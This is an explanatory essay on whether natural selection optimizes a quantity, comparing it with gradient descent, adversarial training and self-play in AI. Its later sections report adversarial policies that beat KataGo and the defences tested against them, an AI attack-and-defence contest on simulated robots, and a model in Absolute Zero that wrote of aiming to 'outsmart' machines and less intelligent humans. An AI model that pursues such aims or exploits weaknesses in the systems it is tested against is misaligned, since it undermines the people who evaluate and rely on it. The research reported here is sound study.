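A process can maximize or minimize a quantity without aiming to. A soap bubble, for example, settles into the shape that holds its air with the least surface area. If natural selection reliably increased some quantity, defenders of the argument from evolution could say that evolution has the equivalent of a loss function. Whether selection does increase any quantity reliably depends on what we assume about genes, population size and the environment.

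### Constant fitness

Natural selection most clearly maximizes something in a simplified version of the moth example from the first section, where the moths reproduce asexually and one type always leaves three offspring and the other four, whatever happens around them. If the two types start out equally common, mean fitness is 3.5. After one generation, the better type makes up four sevenths of the population and mean fitness is about 3.57. After seven generations, the better type makes up 88 percent and mean fitness is 3.88. Mean fitness keeps rising towards 4 because the type with above-average fitness always increases its share of the population.

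The size of each rise follows a simple rule:

increase in mean fitness = variance in fitness ÷ mean fitness

At the start, both types are half an offspring away from the mean, so the variance is 0.25. Dividing that by the mean of 3.5 gives the first rise in the mean, 0.07. By the seventh generation most of the population is of one type, the variance has shrunk to about 0.10, and the next rise is less than 0.03.

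In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. It states that fitness increases at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. Variance is never negative, so many readers concluded that the average fitness of a population must always rise. Fisher encouraged this reading by comparing his theorem to the physical law that entropy increases. But population geneticists knew of models in which average fitness falls.

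George Price resolved the puzzle in 1972 with a reading that Warren Ewens later defended. On this reading, the theorem is true but covers only the part of the change in mean fitness that selection causes by altering gene frequencies, with the environment held constant.

Fisher's theorem leaves out effects such as crowding. Suppose the habitat has room for a fixed number of adults, so that an adult leaves one surviving offspring on average. The two types still reproduce in the ratio of 3 to 4, leaving about 0.86 and 1.14 survivors each. If nothing else changed, one generation of selection would raise the mean from 1 to 1.02. But the average competitor is now better, so each type leaves slightly fewer survivors (0.84 and 1.12), and the mean is still 1. The theorem correctly gives the rise of 0.02, but crowding cancels it. *Limits on the evolutionary rates of biological traits* extends the link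 between variance and the speed of evolution to populations with mutation and drift, but this kind of link does not guarantee that fitness increases overall.

### Wright's landscape

The geneticist Sewall Wright pictured selection as a climb. In his adaptive landscape, each point on the ground stands for a set of gene frequencies, and the height at that point is the mean fitness of a population with those frequencies. Selection moves the population uphill until it reaches a peak, which need not be the highest one. The usual picture of gradient descent is this landscape turned upside down, with loss as the height.

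Whether selection takes the steepest way up depends on how we measure distance, and percentage points are the wrong measure. Suppose 49.5 percent of a population leave two offspring each, another 49.5 percent leave three, and the remaining 1 percent leave four. The steepest route in percentage points is to replace the worst type with the best and leave the middle type's share unchanged. But the best type is so rare that it grows only to 1.6 percent in one generation, while the middle type grows to 59 percent.

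The mathematician Shahshahani used a different measure:

squared distance = sum over all types of (change in share)² ÷ share

A gain of one percentage point now counts as a larger change for a rare type than for a common one. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, explains that among all changes of the same size by this measure, selection produces the one that raises mean fitness most. Statisticians use the same measure to compare probability distributions, so it is not an arbitrary choice made to get this result. As long as each type's fitness stays constant, then, an asexual population does climb the gradient of mean fitness.

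### Recombination, mutation and chance

Sex can break this rule even if every combination of genes has a constant fitness. In a simple example, organisms carry a single copy of each of two genes, one with versions A and a, the other with versions B and b. Organisms with AB or ab leave four offspring, while those with Ab or aB leave two. A population that is half AB and half ab has a mean fitness of 4. But the young of an AB parent and an ab parent can inherit any of the four combinations, so after one round of random mating a quarter of the population is Ab or aB. Mean fitness drops to 3.5 without any selection, since all the parents were equally fit.

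The statistician Patrick Moran showed in 1964 that recombination between interacting genes can lower a population's mean fitness. Wright's picture of populations climbing a landscape of mean fitness therefore fails as a general account of sexual populations, since they can also move downhill.

Mutation also moves populations away from peaks. If 1 percent of the offspring of the four-offspring type mutate into the three-offspring type, a population that starts at the peak average of 4 falls to 3.96 and stays there. Chance does more damage in small populations, because a harmful variant can spread by luck until it replaces the better one.

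In 2005 the biologists Guy Sella and Aaron Hirsh used an idea from physics to describe a quantity that does reach a maximum in some finite populations. At a fixed temperature and volume, a warm gas minimizes free energy, which combines energy with disorder. Its molecules do not settle into the arrangement with the lowest energy, because heat keeps them moving and far more arrangements have higher energy. In the biological version, as *Mutation Bias Favors Protein Folding Stability in the Evolution of Small Populations* summarizes it, the logarithm of fitness replaces minus energy and population size replaces inverse temperature, so a small population corresponds to a hot gas.

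*Mount Fuji's stubby peak* gives a formula for the long-run probability of finding a population with a particular genetic sequence. The formula requires constant fitnesses, reversible mutation, and mutations so rare that nearly all members of the population share one sequence at any time. If all mutations are equally likely, the probability is proportional to the sequence's fitness raised to the power 2*N*, where *N* is the effective population size (roughly, the number of individuals that breed).

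Suppose one sequence has a fitness of 1.01 and a hundred others have a fitness of 1.00. With *N* = 100, the population carries the best sequence only about 7 percent of the time. With *N* = 300 the figure is about 80 percent, and with *N* = 1,000 it is practically 100. For a group of equally fit sequences, Sella and Hirsh's "free fitness" comes to:

free fitness = log of fitness + (log of the number of sequences ÷ 2*N*)

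In the population of 100, the hundred mediocre sequences together score 0.023 and the best one scores 0.010. In the population of 1,000, the mediocre ones together score 0.002, so the best one scores higher. *A coarse-grained biophysical model of sequence evolution* likewise finds that the trait with the highest free fitness depends on population size, although the fitness landscape does not.

Selection, mutation and drift together maximize free fitness, but free fitness would be an odd goal for evolution. A sequence contributes to it by being one of many equally fit sequences, which doesn't benefit the organism that carries it. The maximum also describes probabilities over a very long run, so a particular population may lose fitness at any time.

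### Populations that change their own environment

In every example so far except the crowded moths, each type's fitness was constant, but in nature it cannot stay constant for long. Gyllenberg, Metz and Service (2011), in *When do optimisation arguments make evolutionary sense?*, point out that a population with a constant positive growth rate would grow without limit and one with a constant negative growth rate would die out. Real populations last because they alter their own conditions, for example by eating the food or filling the nest sites. Any type that persists must have a long-run average growth rate of zero. If fitness means long-run growth, bacteria a billion years ago had the same fitness as any animal that holds its numbers today.

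Some other quantity might still increase. Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008), in *When Does Evolution Optimise?*, worked out exactly when one does. They write the long-run growth rate of a rare newcomer as ρ(*X*, *E*), where *X* is its trait and *E* is the environment, including all the other organisms in it. They then look for a score ψ(*X*) such that evolution ends with the highest-scoring trait, whichever traits happen to be available. They call such a score an optimization principle, and they prove that it exists if and only if

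sign of ρ(*X*, *E*) = sign of [ψ(*X*) + φ(*E*)]

Here φ(*E*) is a score for the environment. The newcomer spreads if the two scores add up to more than zero and disappears if they add up to less. An environment may contain thousands of things that matter to an organism, but their combined effect has to come down to one number, so that what is better for one type is never worse for another. (The proof sets aside lasting genetic obstacles of the kind that recombination can create.)

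One of their examples is a bird that needs a nest site. Suppose there are 100 sites, and half of all birds, old and young, survive the winter. In spring the survivors get sites at random, and those without one disappear. To keep the arithmetic simple, each nest belongs to a single bird that reproduces alone. If each nesting bird raises three young, 200 survivors compete every spring, and each has a one in two chance of a site. A mutant that raises four young leaves 2.5 survivors instead of 2, so its numbers grow by a quarter each year at first. Once it has taken over, 250 birds compete for the 100 sites, and each has only a two in five chance. Each nesting bird still replaces itself with exactly one nesting bird.

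Evolution in this example maximizes the number of young per nest and makes life worse for everybody. Metz and colleagues prove that wherever evolution maximizes a score of the trait, it also minimizes a score of the environment's quality. They call this a pessimization or "Verelendungs" principle, after the German word for impoverishment. A well-known case is algae competing for a single nutrient in a tank. If conditions in the tank settle down, the species that can live on the lowest concentration wins, and it leaves too little of the nutrient for the others.

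The condition fails easily. An island with large and small seeds might have birds whose beaks suit one size or the other. Each type of bird leaves the other's seeds uneaten, so a large-beaked mutant can spread among small-beaked birds, and vice versa. An optimization principle would have to score each beak above the other. Describing the environment now takes two numbers, and a variant's success depends on how common its rivals are, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection.

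Even where natural selection maximizes something, the environment helps determine what. Biologists who study life histories often assume that evolution maximizes either lifetime offspring number, *R*₀, or the rate of population growth, *r*. According to Rohr and Loeuille (2022), Mylius and Diekmann first showed in 1995 that the way crowding acts can decide between the two. In an invented example, without crowding, an early breeder has two young at age one and dies, while a late breeder has three young at age two and dies.

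| | Early breeder | Late breeder |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime offspring without crowding | 2 | 3 |
| Yearly growth without crowding | 2-fold | about 1.73-fold |
| Result if crowding kills only newborns | Dies out | Wins |
| Result if crowding kills equally at all ages | Wins | Dies out |

Which quantity selection maximizes can depend on which ages crowding kills. If early breeders have two young at age one, late breeders have three at age two, and each breeds only once, then a stable population of early breeders must lose half its young. If crowding kills only newborns, a late breeder in that population also loses half its young, leaving an average of 1.5, so its type spreads. If crowding kills half of the animals of every age each year, the late breeder's young must survive two such years before they breed. Only a quarter of them do, leaving an average of 0.75, so the type disappears. Selection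 therefore maximizes lifetime offspring in the first case and growth rate in the second, although neither type's uncrowded life history has changed.

It is hard to say how often nature meets the condition. Metz and colleagues call the conditions exceptional, but they note that models that meet them are fairly common among those people devise. Rohr and Loeuille judge that evolution rarely optimizes anything at the level of populations or ecosystems. But biologists who assume optimization often predict traits quite well, as Gyllenberg and colleagues acknowledge. They answer that such work applies more narrowly than it seems to, and that biologists have tested it only within that narrower range. Their answer seems fair, because a biologist may correctly predict how a bird forages by assuming that it maximizes its energy intake, without showing that evolution maximizes one thing across all species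 and times.

### Is selection a form of gradient descent?

Some mathematical results seem to make natural selection and gradient descent look much more alike. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, studied a way of training neural networks without computing a gradient. The program adds a small random number to each parameter and recalculates the loss. If the loss has not gone up, it keeps the change; otherwise it restores the old network and tries another mutation.

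With the one-parameter model from the first section, it is easy to see why this resembles gradient descent. When *w* is 1, small upward mutations lower the loss and downward ones raise it, so the program keeps only the upward ones and *w* drifts towards 3. With many parameters, the successful mutations point in all sorts of directions, but each points at least slightly downhill. Their sideways parts cancel on average, and what remains points straight down the gradient. In a more lenient version that sometimes accepts harmful mutations, the average change per step is

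change in parameters = −(βσ²/2) × gradient of the loss

where σ is the typical size of a mutation and β measures how strictly the program rejects harmful ones. The formula is exact only in the limit of vanishingly small mutations. Whitelam and colleagues also ran the strict version on a network with 7,489 parameters, and the average of 100 runs was almost the same network as the one gradient descent produced.

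If mutations favour no direction and are too small for curvature in the loss to matter, only the gradient can give the average step a direction, which makes the match less surprising. The random part of each step comes from the mutations, whereas in ordinary training it comes from using a small sample of the examples at a time.

The main difficulty for the argument from evolution, however, is that Whitelam and colleagues' proof assumes the loss is a fixed function of one network's parameters, so a given network gets the same score regardless of what other networks exist. They state that more complicated schemes, such as those with populations of communicating networks, do not correspond to simple gradient descent. A similar equivalence holds for large populations that exchange genes, but it also requires a fixed fitness function that does not depend on the rest of the population. Critics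 of the argument deny that natural selection has such a function, so a proof that assumes one cannot be evidence against them.

Frank does without this assumption. He starts from an equation by Price, the same man who clarified Fisher's theorem, and derives a formula that covers both processes:

change = metric × force + bias + noise

In the moth example, we can give the worse type the value 0 and the better type the value 1. The metric is the variance of these values, 0.25, and the force is the slope of relative fitness, 1 ÷ 3.5 or about 0.286. Their product is 0.071, which takes the average from 0.5 to 0.571, the four sevenths from before. For the one-parameter model, the metric is the step size of 0.05 and the force is minus the gradient, 16. Their product is 0.8, which takes *w* from 1 to 1.8. (Bias covers influences such as momentum, the habit of some training programs of carrying part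 of earlier steps into the next one.)

The formula applies widely because it assumes little. Frank calls it "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts" and not an empirical hypothesis. He obtains a type's relative fitness by dividing its frequency after the change by its frequency before, so the formula holds whether mean fitness rises, falls or cycles. He distinguishes this kind of description from most learning algorithms, which start with a rule and calculate the outcome from it. The training program had the force of 16 before *w* changed, but the slope of 0.286 describes what happened to the moths and would have been different if the birds had eaten different ones.

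In a constant environment, selection on an asexual population does work much like gradient descent, by small improvements. But step 1 of the argument from evolution covers all of human ancestry, and the environment changed over that time, not least because it included other people, who were also evolving.

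## What happens to the target when success depends on rivals?

People compete with one another for food, mates and allies, so a trait may have helped one of our ancestors only because few others had it. Biologists usually describe such frequency-dependent selection with the replicator equation:

rate of change of a type's share = its share × (its fitness − average fitness)

If *xᵢ* is the share of type *i*, *fᵢ* its fitness and *f̄* the average fitness of the population, this becomes

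d*xᵢ*/d*t* = *xᵢ* [*fᵢ*(*x*) − *f̄*(*x*)]

As with the moths, a type spreads when it does better than average. The (*x*) means that each fitness depends on the whole mix of types. As the mix changes, the fitnesses change, so a type that is above average now may be below average later.

### Hawks, Doves and trees

The Hawk-Dove game grew out of work that the biologist John Maynard Smith published in 1973 with George Price, whose equation appeared in the previous section. In the game, two animals compete for a prize worth 2 units of fitness. Hawks fight until one is hurt, and the injured animal loses 4 units. Doves only put on a display, and they leave if the other animal attacks.

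| Average payoff to | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

Two Hawks each have an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 4, which averages −1. Two Doves each get the prize half the time and nobody gets hurt, so they average 1. (The payoffs add to a background level of fitness, so −1 means fewer offspring than usual.)

In a population of Doves, the average payoff is 1. A mutant Hawk gets 2 from almost every encounter, so Hawks spread. By the time they make up 10 percent of the population, Hawks average 1.7 and Doves 0.9, and the population average has fallen to 0.98. Hawks keep spreading until they make up half the population, where both types average 0.5. Selection has then halved the average payoff, even though Hawks did better than Doves the whole time they were spreading.

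If the population starts out almost entirely Hawks, Doves spread instead and the average rises from nearly −1 to 0.5. The share of Hawks multiplied by the share of Doves rises in both cases. Such a quantity always exists when there are only two types, because the population can move only back and forth along a line. But this product just measures how evenly mixed the population is, which would be a strange objective for evolution.

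Trees illustrate the same effect. Suppose some bushes in a dense thicket evolve trunks. They shade their neighbours, take more of the water and nutrients, and become more common. But growing a trunk uses energy that a plant could have put into fruit. Once every plant has a trunk, they all shade one another and each produces less fruit than the bushes did. A plant without a trunk would do even worse, because its taller neighbours would shade it.

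### Populations that go round in circles

With three types, selection may never settle down. Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors is worth 1 and a loss −1, and half the population plays rock, 30 percent paper and 20 percent scissors. Paper then averages 0.3, rock −0.1 and scissors −0.2, so paper spreads. Once paper is common, scissors does best, and after that rock. The population's average payoff is always zero, because every win is someone else's loss. Under the replicator equation, the population keeps cycling back to the mix it started with. No score of the mix can rise at every step of the cycle, because it must return to its starting value when the mix does.

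Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively reported a natural version in 1996, in male side-blotched lizards in California. Orange-throated males are aggressive and hold large territories with several females. Blue-throated males hold smaller territories and guard their mates closely. Yellow-throated males look like females and sneak matings. Orange males can take females from blue males but cannot watch all their own, so yellow males do well against them. Blue males do well against yellow males because they guard their mates. Sinervo and Lively estimated mating success from field data and found that each type could spread when rare but was vulnerable to another when common. Over six years the most common colour went from blue to orange to yellow and back to blue. Because this was only one full cycle, their estimates of which type outcompetes which are stronger evidence than the cycle itself.

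Benjamin Kerr and colleagues tested a similar contest in the laboratory in 2002, using three strains of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. One made a toxin, one was sensitive to the toxin and was killed by it, and one was resistant. Resistant cells outgrew the toxin makers because making the toxin slows growth, and sensitive cells outgrew resistant ones because resistance slows growth too. In a well-shaken flask, the toxin makers wiped out the sensitive strain and the resistant strain then displaced the toxin makers, which left only resistant cells. On a plate where the bacteria stayed next to their neighbours, all three strains survived in patches that shifted across the surface as each strain displaced another. The strains competed in the same way in both settings, so which ones lasted depended on whether the bacteria were mixed.

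Different species also change in response to one another, which biologists call coevolution. When cuckoos lay in other birds' nests, selection favours hosts that throw out odd-looking eggs. It then favours cuckoos whose eggs look more like the host's, and so on. In 1973 the palaeontologist Leigh Van Valen argued from fossils that an old group of organisms is about as likely as a young one to die out in the next few million years. He explained this by supposing that every species' rivals, predators and parasites keep improving too. Later palaeontologists have questioned how constant the extinction rate is, but his name for the idea, the Red Queen hypothesis, is still used. It comes from *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which the Red Queen tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can just to stay where she is.

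### Two networks with opposed losses

Some AI training has the same structure. Generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, consist of two networks. The generator produces fake pictures, and the discriminator classifies pictures as real or fake. The discriminator's loss falls when it classifies the pictures correctly, and the generator's loss falls when its fakes pass as real. Engineers write down both losses in advance, but when one network improves, the other's loss tends to rise.

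Loss values can then be hard to interpret, because the same value can occur when training has barely begun and when it has fully succeeded. A discriminator that has learned nothing and guesses 50-50 has a loss of about 0.69 per picture under the standard formula. If the fakes become perfect, even the best discriminator can only guess, so its loss is again about 0.69.

Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, work out what gradient descent does in such cases. In a simple version of their main example, one player controls a number *x* and has the loss *xy*, while the other controls *y* and has the loss −*xy*. Starting from *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, the second player raises *y* to lower its loss, and the first player then lowers *x* to lower its own. Once *x* is negative, the second player lowers *y*. If the steps are tiny, *x* and *y* circle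 forever around the point where both are zero. The first player's loss rises to 0.5, falls to −0.5 and rises again, although each player always changes its number in the direction that lowers its own loss.

To tell when this happens, Balduzzi and colleagues look at how a change in one player's number alters the slope that the other player faces. They collect these effects in a matrix, which always splits into two parts:

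matrix of effects = symmetric part + antisymmetric part

If both players had the loss *xy*, each would affect the other's slope equally, and the matrix would be purely symmetric. Training would then be gradient descent on one shared function, called a potential. With opposed losses *xy* and −*xy*, the effects are equal and opposite, and the matrix is purely antisymmetric. The pair rotates and conserves a quantity, here its distance from the centre, much as an orbiting planet conserves energy. Most games have both a symmetric and an antisymmetric part. For example, if we add *x*²/2 to the first of the opposed losses and *y*²/2 to the second, the pair spirals in to zero.

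Rivalry alone does not produce rotation. In another of their examples, the losses are *x*² + *y*² and −(*x*² + *y*²). These are exactly opposed, but neither player's number changes the other's slope, so the players don't circle. For cases where rotation does occur, they propose a correction to gradient descent that helps it find a stable point. They also note that without a single objective there is no general way to measure progress. People who train networks to make pictures have invented substitute scores, but these can't replace looking at the pictures.

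### Self-play

In self-play, engineers train a program against copies or earlier versions of itself. *SPADE* (2026) traces the method from TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the 1990s, through AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go without any human games, to today's language models. The rules that determine who wins a game of Go stay fixed during training, but the opponent changes, and so do the moves that beat it.

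In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) prove that any two-player game that is symmetric and zero-sum divides into a transitive part, in which the difference between two players' ratings gives the result, and a cyclic part, in which each player's wins and losses cancel out. For example, if program A beats B by 3 points on average, B beats C by 3, and A and C tie, then their average results, counting each program as tying with itself, give ratings of 1, 0 and −1. These ratings predict that A beats B by 1, B beats C by 1, and A beats C by 2. Subtracting these predictions from the actual results leaves a rock-paper-scissors cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by 2.

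The rating plays the same role as the single score that Metz and colleagues require before evolution can be said to maximize anything. If the cyclic part is small, a program that beats its predecessor will usually beat all earlier versions too, and self-play produces steadily stronger players. If the cyclic part is large, self-play can go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, beating the previous version each time without producing a stronger player overall. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the objective is then unclear, because we want a stronger player but cannot say stronger against whom. They propose training a varied population of players, which did much better than ordinary self-play in games where opponents divide limited resources between several battlefields.

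### Go programs that lose to weak players

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by self-play and is far better than any human. The attacker could check which moves KataGo's network would choose in any position. With less than 14 percent of the computing effort that went into KataGo, it won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although cycles had seemed unlikely to matter much at the top level of Go.

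The results form a cycle in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker. The attacker wins by setting up the capture of a large, ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones, and KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late. Even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, the attacker won 72 percent of the games. Human experts have learned the technique and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

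Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer had added ring positions to its self-play games. The resulting version never lost to the original attacker, but further training of that attacker raised its win rate from 0 to 92 percent.
- Nine rounds of alternately training attackers and defenders produced a version that beat nearly all the attackers it had met. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the defender's computing effort, won 81 percent of games against it at a moderate search setting. Another attacker won 42 percent even when the defender searched over 65,000 positions per move.
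- A version of the program with a different type of neural network fell for ring attacks as well.

Changing the type of network did not help, so Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself. A program that only plays opponents with its own strength and habits may never have to learn about dangers that those opponents don't exploit. They have not tested this directly, but it fits the results. Winning was the criterion in every game KataGo played against itself, yet the training did not produce a player that could beat everyone. The second defence, which is closest to an arms race in nature, mostly taught the defender to beat the attackers it had already faced.

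### Language models as their own rivals

Researchers were already applying self-play to language models in 2024, and several newer methods aim to avoid having to collect questions and answers from people. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) have one model both invent programming problems and solve them. A computer runs the code to check the answers. The solver gets 1 for a correct answer, and the proposer's reward is

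reward = 1 − solver's success rate, or 0 if the solver always succeeds or always fails

If the solver solves a problem in two of eight attempts, the proposer earns a reward of 0.75. Once the solver succeeds in seven of eight, the same problem earns 0.125, and at eight of eight it earns nothing. The same formula therefore favors different problems as the solver improves. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) describes a similar loop for mathematical planning problems, in which a stronger solver drives the proposer to write harder ones.

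The method of Zhao and colleagues raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model that was already good at code from 40.2 to 50.4 on outside tests of coding and mathematics. The moving target may explain little of this gain. In a separate test on a general 7-billion-parameter model, they trained only the solver and did not reward the proposer's skill, and the final score was 45.4 instead of 46.8. They also report an "uh-oh moment", when a version based on another model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart" intelligent machines and less intelligent humans. Neither reward formula includes such an aim, but a single passage cannot show that self-play caused the statement.

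Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, had models play noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and a negotiation game against themselves. The win rate against a slightly earlier version gave no sign of improvement, staying between 50 and 52 percent at each reported stage from step 16 of training to step 384. But the model's average on eight reasoning tests it had not trained on rose from 34.0 to 44.5 percent. When they trained a model against a fixed opponent instead, its win rate rose from 0 to 62.5 percent, but its gains on reasoning levelled off. Liu and colleagues think it had found ways to exploit that one opponent. They needed tests outside the games to find out that the training with the more impressive win rate was less useful.

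The choice of training game also mattered, even though the reward in all three games depended only on the result. When models trained on single games played each other at Pig Dice, which was new to all of them, the model trained on poker won 91.7 percent of its games and the model trained on negotiation won 1.1 percent.

An experiment closer to evolution uses Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) use a language model to mutate the programs, and they keep the fitter ones. In each round they evolve a program to beat the winners of all earlier rounds. At each moment, the programs still running split that moment's points equally, and a program's fitness is its total. In a battle between two programs, which has 2 points in all, a program that survives to the end gets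 1 point if its rival also survives and 1.5 if the rival crashes halfway through. The formula is fixed, but a program's fitness is defined only for a given set of opponents.

Kumar and colleagues first evolved programs against one fixed human-written opponent each. Together these programs beat or tied 283 of 294 human-written ones, but a single program beat or tied only about 28 percent of them. Over successive rounds against new winners, the programs did better against human-written opponents they had never faced. Across 96 separate runs, they also became slightly more alike in behaviour, though not in code. A moving target therefore need not lead to random results. Keeping the old winners as opponents helped. When each new program faced up to ten previous winners instead of just the latest, rock-paper-scissors cycles became 77 percent rarer. Natural selection has no such archive, because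 extinct predators no longer affect which prey survive.

*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) describes a similar contest on two simulated robots, a car and a walking machine. Over eight generations, AI coding agents write attacks and another agent writes defences. By the fifth and sixth generations, attackers had begun to target the newest defence itself. Each robot had only one run, so we cannot tell how typical this is, but the Red Queen hypothesis predicts it.

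### What the engineer still decides

Defenders of the argument from evolution can use these cases to reply that "leave more descendants than your rivals" is a rule for winning, like the rule in Core War, and that a changing environment only changes what satisfies it. The comparison is fair when it comes to predicting what a process will build, since one cannot tell from the rules of Go that KataGo would misjudge rings, or from the definition of fitness that some male lizards would evolve to look like females. Critics object that training keeps its criterion fixed while evolution kept changing its own. This is a good point about a network that classifies pictures, but a weaker one about self-play, where a fixed criterion can favour different skills from one month to the next.

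However, people chose Core War's scoring rule before the first battle, and the computer calculates each score from it. They also chose the game and which old opponents to keep, and they could test the programs against outsiders. When attackers exposed KataGo's weakness, its developer could call it a weakness and add new positions to the training, though this didn't fully fix it. Yellow-throated lizards exploit a weakness in orange ones, but no one set up their contest to produce better lizards.

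This control depends on being able to state what counts as winning. According to *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026), most self-play with language models is still in areas such as code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) lists tasks that can't be verified automatically as a direction for future work. For such tasks, developers often use a reward model, a network trained to imitate human or AI judgements, so the rule for winning is itself learned.

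## Are organisms designed to maximize inclusive fitness?

Many animals help their neighbours in ways that reduce their own reproduction. A honeybee worker collects pollen to feed her mother's larvae and has no offspring of her own. This seems hard to explain by natural selection, because a gene that lowers its carriers' reproduction should become rarer.

The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane saw part of the answer in 1955, as Birch recounts in *The Philosophy of Social Evolution*. Haldane imagined a rare gene that makes people jump into a river to save a drowning child, at a one in ten risk of drowning themselves. If the child is the rescuer's child, brother or sister, there is an even chance that it carries the gene too, so such rescues save an average of five copies of the gene for every copy lost. With nephews and grandchildren the ratio is only two and a half to one, and with a first cousin's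 child, rescues lose more copies on average than they save. Haldane thought that such genes could become established only in small populations, where most drowning children are fairly close relatives of the rescuer.

### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 William Hamilton, then a graduate student, showed that the gene need not be rare and the population need not be small. It is enough that animals interact with relatives more often than they would by chance. Biologists now call his condition for a helping gene to spread Hamilton's rule:

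relatedness × benefit > cost, or *rb* > *c*

The benefit is the number of extra offspring the relative has, and the cost is the number the helper gives up. Suppose a helper gives up one offspring so that her full sister can raise three more. The relatedness of full sisters is 1/2. Half of 3 is 1.5, which exceeds the cost of 1, so helping spreads.

People often explain relatedness as the probability that two animals share a gene. But if nearly everyone in a population carries a gene, strangers share it too. Rubin (2024), in *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection*, points out that relatedness compares relatives with the rest of the population, and she gives it as a difference:

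*r* = P(partner has the gene, if the actor has it) − P(partner has the gene, if the actor lacks it)

Suppose 60 percent of the population are helpers. To keep the genetics simple, assume that a sister has an even chance of having the same version of the gene through common descent, and is otherwise as likely to be a helper as a random member of the population. A helper's sister then helps with a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, and a non-helper's sister with a probability of 0.3, a difference of 0.5.

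We can check the rule by counting offspring. If every female has four young when nobody helps, helpers average 4 − 1 + 3 × 0.8 = 5.4 and non-helpers average 4 + 3 × 0.3 = 4.9. Helpers average 0.5 more, which matches the rule (1.5 − 1).

### How to count inclusive fitness

This direct count uses the gene's frequency in the population, which biologists rarely know. Levin and Grafen (2019) explain in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* that Hamilton found such calculations unwieldy and looked for a measure centred on what one animal does to others. The result was inclusive fitness, which leaves out the help an animal receives and weights the help it gives by relatedness. The table shows the inclusive fitness of two females whose sisters both help them.

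| | Helper | Non-helper |
|---|---|---|
| Own offspring | 6 | 7 |
| After removing the 3 due to her sister's help | 3 | 4 |
| After adding half of the 3 she gives her sister | 4.5 | 4 |

The non-helper has more offspring, but the helper has the higher inclusive fitness, and it is helping that spreads.

The middle row is easy to forget. Suppose that help is worth only 1.5 offspring to the sister. Half of that is 0.75, less than the cost of 1, so helping should decline. A direct count gives the same result, since helpers now average 4.2 young and non-helpers 4.45. But if we keep the offspring that helpers owe to their sisters and also add 0.75 for the help they give, helpers score 4.95 and appear to do better than non-helpers. This counts the same help twice, once for the sister who gave it and once for the sister who received it. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (Wild and West,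 2026) traces the mistake to a definition that the entomologist E. O. Wilson published in 1975. Alan Grafen pointed out the mistake in 1982.

### Three claims

Biologists have made at least three claims for Hamilton's theory, and they often run them together:

1. Hamilton's rule predicts whether a gene for a social behaviour will become more common.
2. Selection raises the average inclusive fitness of a population.
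3. Organisms behave as if they were trying to maximize their own inclusive fitness.

Only claim 3 describes organisms as if they had a goal. Claim 1 is about the frequency of one gene, and claim 2 is about an average over the whole population.

Even when claim 2 is true, it can be a poor guide to how well a population is doing. Suppose a female can raise one extra offspring by stealing food that would have fed 1.5 of her sister's offspring. Her inclusive fitness rises by 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, so stealing spreads. Once every female steals, average inclusive fitness by Hamilton's count has risen from 4 to 4.25, but the average number of offspring has fallen from 4 to 3.5.

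Inclusive fitness leaves out the effects of other animals on the one we are scoring, which is the feature that matters for claim 3. Wild and West set two conditions for a quantity that organisms could appear to maximize. The organism must control it, and selection must favour genes that raise it. An animal's own offspring count fails the first condition because it depends partly on whether others help. In the example with the sisters, it also fails the second, because helping spreads even though it lowers the helper's own count. Stuart West, Andy Gardner and Grafen hold that only inclusive fitness captures what social adaptations are for.

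### When effects do not add up

In these examples, each sister's help has the same effect whatever the other sister does. Suppose instead that a helper has to leave her nest. If both sisters help, both nests stand unguarded, and each sister loses another 0.6 offspring. (The benefit is 3 and the cost 1, as before.) Whether helping spreads now depends on how often helpers are paired with other helpers:

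0.5 × 3 − 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.5 × share of helpers) > 1

The bracket is the probability that a helper's sister also helps. If 10 percent of the population help, the left side is 1.17 and helping spreads. If 90 percent help, it is 0.93 and helping declines. The two sides are equal when two thirds help, so the population settles there. Each behaviour does better when it is uncommon enough, so no fixed scores for helping and not helping can describe what selection favours.

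Some biologists keep the original rule in such cases by estimating *b* and *c* from the population. They use regression, which finds the values that make a simple sum of the two effects fit the offspring counts as closely as possible. For the sisters, this gives:

| Share of helpers | Fitted benefit | Fitted cost | Half the benefit minus the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 2.78 | 1.22 | +0.17 |
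| Two thirds | 2.67 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 90 percent | 2.62 | 1.38 | −0.07 |

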